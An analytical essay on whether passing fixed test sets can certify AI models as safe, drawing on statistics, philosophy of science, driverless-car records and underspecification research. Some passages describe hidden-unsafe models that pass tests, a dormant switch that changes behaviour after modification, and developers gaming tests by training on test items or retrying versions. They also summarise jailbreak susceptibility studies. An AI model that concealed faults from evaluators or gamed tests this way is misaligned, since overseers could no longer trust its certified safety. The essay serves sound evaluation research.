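# Whether Passing a Fixed Test Set Can Certify That an AI Model Is Safe

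## What a passed test shows and what a certificate claims

Companies and regulators often judge an AI model with a fixed test set, which is a list of inputs and pass criteria chosen before the assessment and applied unchanged to each model. The inputs might be photographs with known contents, old loan applications, or requests for instructions to build a bomb. If the model meets the criteria, it passes, and someone then describes it in a brochure or a regulator's file, usually as "safe", "robust" or "compliant". That description usually covers much more than the test set did.

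*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind for chatbots, run by the nonprofit association MLCommons. The assessor sends the chatbot a hidden set of prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice on health or law. Several language models trained for the job mark whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small share of the marks. The chatbot then gets one of five grades. The top grade, Excellent, means that under 0.1% of its answers broke the rules.

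Suppose a chatbot earns that grade and its seller writes, "This model is safe." Ghosh and colleagues would not endorse that claim. They write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety", and the first version of their test covers only text in US English, with one prompt and one answer at a time, so it cannot detect a hazard that builds up over a long conversation. The grade is still some evidence of safety, and the seller's claim may well be true. How much of the claim the grade supports depends on what the seller means by "safe".

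### Five claims in one sentence

The seller could be claiming any of the following:

1. On the tested inputs, the model's outputs met the criteria.
2. On new inputs from the same source as the test inputs, the model will rarely fail.
3. On inputs of a different kind, the model will also behave acceptably.
4. The model will stay acceptable after somebody modifies it, for instance by training it further.
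5. The developer made the model in an acceptable way, for instance without using data it had no right to use.

The test record settles the claim about the tested inputs, unless the model's answers vary between runs. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer in the test can get a harmful one later.

For new inputs from the same source, the relevant measure is the failure rate, the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random from that source. If the assessor drew the test inputs at random from it, ordinary sampling statistics turns a pass into an upper limit on the failure rate across the whole source, including millions of inputs that nobody tried. Critics of testing tend to understate how strong this result is. But the limit does not apply to inputs from other sources, and it certainly does not apply to the model's behavior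 after a later update. Evidence of how the developer made the model has to come largely from development records. This is one reason why a conformity assessment, the legal procedure that shows a product meets the requirements set for it, can consider more than test results.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want regulators to match evidence to the exact claim on which a decision relies. In one of their examples, a hiring system accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer who treats a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence is making a new claim, which the accuracy figures do not test. In a more favourable example, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina agreed closely with specialists' readings of the same images, and biology explains why the disease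 should be visible there. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as evidence that the software can detect the disease. Whether a particular clinic should use the software's output to refer patients is a separate question, because its patients and cameras may differ from those in the evaluation.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) takes a stricter view of tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons design. An assessor who concludes from a model's failure at a practice task that it could not do the real one assumes that the testers thought of every route to harm, that any model able to do the real task could also do the practice one, and that the testers got the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that unless developers justify such assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They would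 still run the tests for the information. Their rule seems right for inputs of a different kind from those tested, but it requires little for new inputs from the same source, since random sampling is itself the justification.

### Models that give the same answers

Adding more tests does not by itself support the wider claims, because a different model could have given the same answers. Such a model is a behaviourally identical alternative, a term with two senses. In the first, the two models match only on the test set. The crudest example is a table that stores a good answer for every test input and nothing for any other. Santos-Grueiro (2026) bases formal theorems about language models on a version of this sense in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. In the second, the models match on every possible input, so nobody who sees only inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

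Suppose, for example, that a lender's model looks at three features of an applicant, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and computes a weighted sum. The lender approves anyone who scores 2 or more. Model A has the weights (2, 1, 0) and Model B has the weights (1, 0, 1). The assessor tests both models on two applicants.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), tested | 2, approve | 2, approve |
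| (0, 1, 1), tested | 1, reject | 1, reject |
| (1, 1, 0), untested | 3, approve | 1, reject |

The two models have identical test records, including the exact scores, but they disagree about the first applicant the assessor left out.

Infinitely many other sets of weights give the same test results. Any weights of the form (2 − t, 1 − t, t) give the tested applicants scores of 2 and 1, whatever number t is. The untested applicant then scores 3 − 2t, which can be any number. Two test cases put only two conditions on three unknown weights, so one weight can be chosen freely. Whenever a weighted sum has more free weights than tested cases, someone can change the weights without changing any test result.

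Testing (1, 1, 0) as well would supply the missing information. Its score fixes t and with it all three weights, so the assessor can then work out every applicant's score without running the model. Not every extra test helps. Suppose the third feature can take the value 2. The applicant (1, 1, 2) is the sum of the two already tested and scores 3 for every value of t, so testing it would reveal nothing new. The first two tests are therefore enough to determine the score of at least one untested applicant, provided the model really is a weighted sum.

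Large neural networks have billions of adjustable weights, while a test set may have only a few thousand inputs. This difference does not by itself prove that a harmful model could give the same test results, because neural networks are not weighted sums and two different settings of their weights can compute the same function. But with so many adjustable weights, there is no reason to expect the test results alone to determine how the model behaves on other inputs.

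Two models can give the same output on every possible input and still behave differently once someone modifies them. Suppose the lender's programmer writes Model A's score a second way, as twice the first feature, plus the second, plus s times 5 times the third, with s set to 0. This program agrees with Model A on every possible applicant. If somebody changes s to 1, the score of an applicant with only the third feature rises from 0 to 5, and the rejection becomes an approval. While s stays at 0, the switch doesn't affect any claim about inputs, tested or untested, because a model that gives the same outputs everywhere is exactly as safe everywhere. The switch does matter to the claim about modification, and it may matter to the claim about how the developer made the model if somebody put it there on purpose.

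### What a pass does to the odds

The possibility that an unsafe model could have passed matters only to the extent that the model being assessed might be unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, quantifies this. The odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the test result is under one hypothesis than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that the evidence affects the calculation only through this ratio. So if two models would certainly produce the same test record, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the test does not change their relative odds.

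In a hypothetical pool of candidate models, 80% are safe and always pass the test, 15% are unsafe and pass with probability 0.01, and 5% are unsafe and always pass. Out of 100 candidates, 80 + 0.15 + 5 = 85.15 are expected to pass. Dividing each group's contribution by that total gives its share of the passing models.

| Kind of model | Share before | Probability of passing | Share after a pass |
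|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 1 | about 94% |
| Unsafe, usually caught | 15% | 0.01 | about 0.2% |
| Unsafe, always passes | 5% | 1 | about 5.9% |

Passing the test lowered the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 6%, and the model almost certainly has none of the faults that the test can catch. But the odds of safe against hidden-unsafe are still 16 to 1, the same as before the test (80 to 5). The share of hidden-unsafe models rose slightly because the test removed most of the models with detectable faults.

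More tests of the same kind would hardly help. If the assessor caught all of the 15%, the share of safe models would be 80 out of 85, or 94.1%, and more such tests could not raise it further. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point with epidemics. The same number of recorded cases can result from a few infections that doctors mostly detect or many that they mostly miss, and we cannot tell which from more counts of the same kind. We need a new kind of evidence, such as a survey of how many infections doctors miss.

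Passing the test cannot establish the 5% figure for hidden-unsafe models, but the chance that a passing model is safe depends heavily on it. Titelbaum gives a medical example in which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. A patient who started at even odds is now 90% likely to be ill, while one who started at 1 in 1,000 is still under 1%. In the pool of models, if the hidden-unsafe kind made up the whole 20%, a pass would leave the assessor at 80%, where she began. But she does not need a precise figure. If she has grounds to put the hidden kind between 1% and 5%, with other unsafe models making up the rest of the 20%, a pass puts the chance of safety between about 94% and 98.5%. That is plenty for a film recommender but may not be enough for a medical device.

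### Would the test have failed?

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion mostly without using prior probabilities. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions on evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very likely to do worse on the test if it were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. The weakest version of this requirement says only that there is no evidence for a claim if the method was practically bound to favour it whether or not it was true. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, calls such a case "bad evidence, no test".

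Her example is a real case from Duke University, which ran clinical trials from 2007 to 2010 around a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for which patient. Over 100 patients signed up. Researchers normally hold back part of their data to check such a model on cases it has not seen. According to a student who raised the alarm, the Duke team had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and had removed more than half of the originals. Two researchers at another cancer centre, Baggerly and Coombes, reran the method with training and test data kept properly separate, and its predictions were no better than chance. A test set needs to be fixed because an assessor who may drop cases after seeing the results can make a failing model pass.

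Nobody cheated in the pool of candidate models, yet a pass is good evidence against only some faults. The test is severe for the faults it usually catches, since a model with one of them would have failed 99 times in 100, but it does not test for the hidden faults at all. On average, an unsafe model from this pool would pass about a quarter of the time, but that figure hides the difference between the two kinds of fault, which a buyer needs to know. Mayo also insists that being well tested and being probable are different properties, and the example supports her. The claim "this model has no hidden fault" was 95% probable before the test and is about 94% probable after it, even though nothing has tested the claim.

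She objects that people using some Bayesian methods leave out alternatives. She takes an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, in which somebody sees one white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the comparison favours the first without limit. But one white swan does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% or 60% of swans are white. An assessor makes the same mistake if she forgets the hidden-unsafe kind of model and compares only safe models with the kind that the test catches. A pass then raises her probability that the model is safe to 99.8%. The arithmetic is correct, but the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The *Inductive Logic* entry, which is sympathetic to Bayesian methods, concedes that a probability worked out over a list of known alternatives is only an upper limit on the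 true one, since somebody may think of another alternative.

### Which alternatives count

If an alternative that nobody has thought of can undermine a test, no test ever supports anything. The philosopher Alan Chalmers raised a version of this objection against Mayo, arguing that scientific theories always go beyond their evidence and so could never pass a severe test. Mayo replied in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* that high severity does not require infallibility. That reply is fair, but it leaves open which alternatives an assessor has to take seriously.

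Philosophers of science have long debated this problem as underdetermination, the idea that the available evidence may not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. As in the lender's problem, there is one equation with two unknowns. The entry also gives the example that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, however large.

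Some philosophers have tried to show that every scientific theory has rivals that no observation could distinguish from it. Andre Kukla argued that we can construct a rival to any theory by supposing that the world obeys the theory when somebody is observing and obeys a different one the rest of the time. Kyle Stanford answered that this is a version of Descartes' deceiving demon, which casts doubt on every belief equally and so gives no special reason to doubt a scientific one. Philip Kitcher advised waiting until somebody produces an actual rival and then judging how serious it is.

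That answer is good for planets, because nobody has any reason to think they move differently when unobserved. The recipe is more realistic for software, since a competent programmer can, in an afternoon, write a program that behaves one way on a known list of inputs and another way on the rest. Kitcher's demand is therefore fair to make of anyone who doubts a certificate, and the doubter can often meet it by building or training a second model that passes the same tests and showing what it does on other inputs.

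Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin add two points that help the assessor. First, what people can observe changes as instruments improve, so two theories that nobody can tell apart today may be distinguishable later. Similarly, an assessor with white-box access, who can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, is better placed than one with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs. Second, two theories with the same observable consequences may still differ in how well other evidence supports them. Training records and the history of similar models are evidence of this sort, and they can make it more or less likely that a model is the hidden-unsafe kind, even though the test cannot.

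Despite his reply to Kukla, Stanford worries about rivals that nobody has conceived yet. Newton's mechanics fitted the evidence of its day, but so did later theories that no one at the time had imagined. He thinks this has happened in nearly every field of science. Assessors of AI models have a much shorter history to learn from and little reason to think their own lists of rivals are complete.

Certifying a model does not require identifying the one true account of it, however. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a proposed action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. If the toy lender never sees an applicant like (1, 1, 0), or would accept either decision, the difference between Model A and Model B is no reason to withhold a certificate for that use. The alternatives that matter are those for which the certificate would be false. Before signing, an assessor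 needs to determine which of these would also have passed the test and how probable they are.

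## Driverless cars: how far a record without failures reaches

When an assessor draws the test inputs at random from those the model will meet in use, a short formula gives the upper limit that a clean record puts on the failure rate. If the model's failure rate is p, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With a high failure rate, a long clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The assessor decides how much luck she is prepared to believe in, usually 5%, and solves

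(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n random tests without a failure, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If a chatbot handles 1,000 random requests without a failure, the limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. The limit is the same whether users later send ten thousand requests or ten billion, because the formula uses only the number of tests. But 0.3% may be too high. At 10 million such requests a day, a failure rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, the threshold for the top grade in the AILuminate chatbot test, takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

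*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what "95% confidence" means here: if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record this long without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the rate is below the limit has passed a severe test. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the claim is true, but that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

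### Miles without a death

Engineers have applied this reasoning in detail to driverless cars. Miles on public roads are not a fixed test set, since nobody lists them in advance, but they come from real use, as the formula requires. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

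Showing that a car is safe takes the fewest miles when its record is clean. A car that is only somewhat safer than a human driver will still kill people, so the assessor must distinguish between two similar death rates. Showing a rate 20% below the human one takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method, and Zhao and colleagues calculate that about 43 people would die over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before a car goes on sale.

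Aviation regulators set a much harder target. They expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one test rig or about 340 years for a thousand rigs running in parallel.

In a 1993 paper on software, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described requirements of this kind as ultra-high reliability, meaning reliability so great that no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. They pointed out that an assessor who knows almost nothing else about a program, and sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. In another paper that year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered an obvious way around the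 problem: running several separately written programs and letting them vote. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would hardly ever fail together if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and confirming that the failures are independent would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

### What earlier evidence is worth

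An assessor usually has some evidence about a car's safety before it reaches the road. Its designers may have added a simple emergency system that stops it safely if the main software fails. Such a system often does not need machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. The assessor can use Bayes' rule to take this evidence into account, but the standard calculation requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely know enough to justify that much detail. Choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience may add unjustified optimism, which a record with few or no failures will not correct.

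Zhao and colleagues ask her for much less. She might say only that she is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that would leave her least confident after the test and uses that level of confidence.

In the worst case for a clean record, all of her 10% doubt is on a death rate just above the human one, because a car with a much higher rate would probably have killed someone by now. The other 90% is on a rate exactly a hundredth of the human one, the highest that her statement allows. She therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. For 95% confidence she needs odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to reach 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the ratio a little, and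 it reaches 19/9 after 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million, so the earlier evidence reduces the driving required by about 200 million miles, although "95% confidence" means different things in the two calculations. Weak earlier evidence increases the driving required. An assessor who starts only 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a likelihood ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

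The saving depends entirely on the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved to be free of dangerous faults. That is reasonable for railway signals, but driverless cars have a much shorter history, and an assessor who wants a favourable answer has a lot of room to choose which systems to compare. The method does provide some protection against overclaiming, because no amount of failure-free driving can justify a claim stricter than the goal she started with, and deaths greatly increase the mileage she needs. After 43 deaths, she would need about 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, about 16 times RAND's figure.

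The detail in the failure records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a safety monitor, a part of the car's software that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. But while it has no failures, the required number of clean decisions is the same whichever kind the log would have recorded.

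After a single failure, it can matter enormously whether the log records the type of failure. If the log shows only that the monitor failed once, the assessor can regain her 95% confidence after enough further clean decisions. If it shows that the monitor missed a danger, she may never regain it. Unless she has evidence that even good monitors occasionally miss dangers, she cannot rule out that an acceptable monitor would never miss one, which would make this monitor unacceptable. With evidence that both kinds of failure have some minimum probability, she can recover, but in one of Salako and Muhammad's cases it takes about 10 trillion further decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as she would need with the vaguer log. An assessor who ignores the type of failure because she is unsure of it therefore makes the monitor look better, even if she means to be cautious.

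### The record of one fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its latest comparison with human drivers on September 24, 2026. By the end of June, its cars had driven over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

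A more detailed breakdown from Waymo runs to March 2026, when the total was 220.6 million miles. Its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 50. If the cars were no safer than people, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be less than one in a quadrillion. The upper 95% limit is about 8 such crashes over that distance, which is about 84% below the human figure. This is very strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same kind of miles in the same cities, including miles that nobody has driven yet.

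Waymo made the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Its crash counts come from reports that the federal road-safety regulator requires from every operator of driverless cars, and Waymo publishes a list that matches its figures to those reports. The human figures are less certain. They come largely from police records, and the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 73%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, so if the police missed any, the true human rate is higher than the one it uses.

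The reduction varied considerably by city and type of crash. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco but by 62% in Los Angeles. Those between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end crashes fell by 48%. The 82% average is therefore unlikely to carry over unchanged to another city, or to a different mix of streets in the same one.

The record is still too short to judge deaths alone. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have caused about 3 deaths in 270 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would only just have reached the rule of three's limit. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its comparison does not support a separate claim about deaths. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

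### When the limit stops applying

The figures above hold only if the test inputs are random draws from real use. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no significant snow, but in July 2026 it was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, which gets plenty. Miles driven in Phoenix are not a random sample of winter driving in Denver. Testers who write hazardous prompts for a chatbot are not sampling what its users ask, so a limit computed from those prompts applies only to prompts of that kind. Image classifiers with the same score on one source of photographs can have very different scores on another. Even a random sample will almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs once in a billion requests.

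The system also has to stay the same. Developers typically update driverless cars while road testing continues, and a strict assessor would restart the count with each version. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to cover a new version or a new city. In their example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

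This last result occurs despite the old version's success because the worst case now includes a 20% chance that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. Failure-free miles by the old version are what we would expect in that case, so they cannot reduce its probability, and only the new version's own driving can. The assessor also had strong evidence for the old version before its road tests, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

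A long record without failures is also weaker evidence if the results are not independent. An assessor learns little more from a thousand rewordings of one request than from the original, and a thousand miles on the same sunny motorway are similarly repetitive. Salako and Muhammad calculate that if an assessor doubts that successive results are independent, her confidence at first rises with each clean result, much as it would if she assumed independence, but later falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long clean run can be more typical of a system operating in a long easy stretch than of one that is reliable everywhere. The remedy is to vary the conditions rather than extend the same run.

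Somebody also has to notice the failures. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and they accept that the answer depends on the simulation. With chatbots, a failure counts only if the person or model marking the answers detects it.

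### Tests that the developer has seen

A list of questions is easy to memorise, unlike road traffic. If a developer trains a model on the test inputs or close copies of them (the table of stored answers is the extreme case), the test is no longer a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, so the rule of three no longer applies.

Training on similar cases can have this effect without any copying. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in one safety test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Someone who saw only the test score would have concluded that the model had become safer overall. The audits were informative because the training had not targeted them.

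A developer can also spoil a test set without training on it, by using it too often. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 random prompts that allows no failures. If the developer submits 20 versions, each with that failure rate and each failing on unrelated prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer can then release that version with a clean record, even though it is no better than the others. The rule of three allows for luck in a single attempt, so an assessor needs to know how many attempts the developer made.

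Hiding the prompts, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, prevents developers from training on them directly, but developers can still attempt the test repeatedly. An assessor can limit the number of attempts, or draw a new random sample from the same source each time and count every result. Either way, the test set stays fixed during each assessment, but developers can't keep optimizing for it indefinitely.

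### The regulators' answer

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved rules that add audits and continued monitoring to driving tests, rather than making the tests longer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. A manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human. It must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. It needs an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life. Once the cars are in use, it must keep monitoring and reporting on their performance.

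Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, monitoring in service, and the safety case, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The EU had already moved in this direction with its 2022 regulation on automated driving systems. According to a recital to that regulation, available on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must supplement the tests with documents showing that there is no unreasonable risk over the system's lifetime, because the systems are so complex.

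An audit of how a company designs and checks its cars can supply earlier evidence that reduces the test miles needed under conservative Bayesian inference, although somebody still has to judge how strong that evidence is. Monitoring after launch can reveal the effect of an update or a first winter, and over time it covers the hundreds of millions of miles that no company could drive beforehand. But passengers and pedestrians bear some of the risk while the evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad point to work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini on limiting that risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as safe operation justifies more confidence.

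The new UN regulation is not yet law. On July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent notice of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force around January 30, 2027. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. An official of the working party that prepared the draft told AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that he expected it to take effect in January 2027 and that a few manufacturers were ready to start.

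## Image classifiers with the same score and different failures

An image classifier's score on ordinary photographs puts no limit on how often it will misclassify blurred ones. Developers nonetheless tend to treat two classifiers with the same score as interchangeable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same classifier many times. The resulting models had almost identical scores on the usual test but differed considerably on other tests.

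A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training source. If those models differ in some other way that matters, an arbitrary detail of the training determines which one the process returns.

One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns: β, the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.3. An illness lasting one day with β = 1.3 fits the counts, and so does one lasting ten days with β = 0.4. In the first case about 3% of the population will be ill at the peak, and in the second about 40%. A program that fits the model to the counts will return one answer or the other depending on where it starts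 its search. Doctors could settle the question by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

For their main test on images, D'Amour and colleagues used ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying them. They trained fifty of these networks, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

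On ordinary test photographs, the fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then ran several stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a way that matters when the model is used. Most used distorted copies of the ordinary photographs. Another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

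| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.11 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The spread in scores on pixelated images was more than twenty times the spread on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on any of the distortions, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would not have helped. A good score on one distortion also did not reliably predict a good score on another.

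The networks also disagreed more often than one would expect from their ordinary scores. A typical pair gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs and to about half of those in ObjectNet. An assessor who kept every answer from the test set could therefore tell the networks apart, but would still not know which one handled pixelation best.

More training data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirty copies of a much larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The copies differed only in the final stage of training. They averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones. Compared with the first experiment, the standard deviation across copies fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose to 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

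### Failures that every copy shares

The drop in average accuracy on pixelated images is much larger than the spread between seeds. Even the better ResNet-50 networks did badly on these images, so the choice of seed would hardly have affected whether a certificate promising good performance on them was correct.

D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from structural failure, in which training and use differ so that a model must behave wrongly to get the best possible score on the ordinary test. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training photographs. The ink would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Retraining with a new random seed would not help, since any model with the best score would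 use the ink.

When a failure comes from underspecification, a model with the right behaviour could score just as well, so the developer can't identify it from the test score alone. The developer can then add a stress test and keep the copy that does best on it. Fixing a structural failure requires changing the training data, or at least removing the misleading feature.

Training several copies helps an assessor distinguish underspecification from a structural problem. If the copies fail in different ways, the process is underspecified. If they all fail alike, she has reason to suspect a structural cause, but she can't be sure. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data. The copies may all share a tendency that comes from the network's design.

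### Eyes and skin

The same group examined two medical systems designed for real use. The first checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The researchers made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. Clinics use many different cameras, so the software would probably encounter unfamiliar types.

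The ten versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some of this is expected, because the new camera supplied only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and scores from small samples vary more by chance. The researchers allowed for this and still found a difference (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 1,000. They also compared two versions in detail and found that their disease probabilities were about equally trustworthy for the four familiar types of camera, but that one version's were less trustworthy than the other's for the new type.

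The evidence from the second system, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Ten versions of it appeared to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for the result on type IV of a standard six-point scale (p = 0.03), but could easily explain the results on type II (p = 0.29) and the other two types tested. If the four comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as striking as type IV's about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they give a reason to check each skin type, but not much more.

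### Seeds and the safety of language models

Random choices in training also affect how language models respond to harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) further trained small language models on harmless questions and answers, five times each with different random seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The further training made every model less safe. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap came from randomness in how the model chose its words, since repeated tests of the same model also gave somewhat different scores.

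Here the score changed, so an assessor who tested both versions would have noticed the difference. The danger is that the developer releases a version she hasn't tested.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text, then gave every resulting model the same safety training twice with different seeds, which made 150 models. They sent each model over 3,000 prompts designed to get around its safety training and compared which prompts worked on which models.

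Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text and 0.779 for models trained on different text. A model's weak points therefore depended much more on the particular run than on the text. However, the choice of text accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model gave in, although this estimate is imprecise.

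Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the new models correlated with the old ones at about 0.84, not much more than models from a separate run did. Tiny differences in the order of a chip's calculations seem to be enough to change the result of training. So a certificate should apply to one particular set of weights, because a developer who repeats the training may get a model with different weaknesses.

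Nobody has shown that large models vary as much. Chang and colleagues tested models with at most a billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, because repeating the pretraining of a large model is so expensive. In one comparison of final-stage training on a model with 8 billion weights, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe answers never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points between two seeds. The rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points, so a developer who measured only unsafe answers would have missed most of the variation.

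### When the ordinary score does predict the rest

Ordinary test scores are often very useful for choosing a model to use on unfamiliar data. They would be of little use if small accidents of training always decided how a model behaves on such data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models of many designs and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data from a different source.

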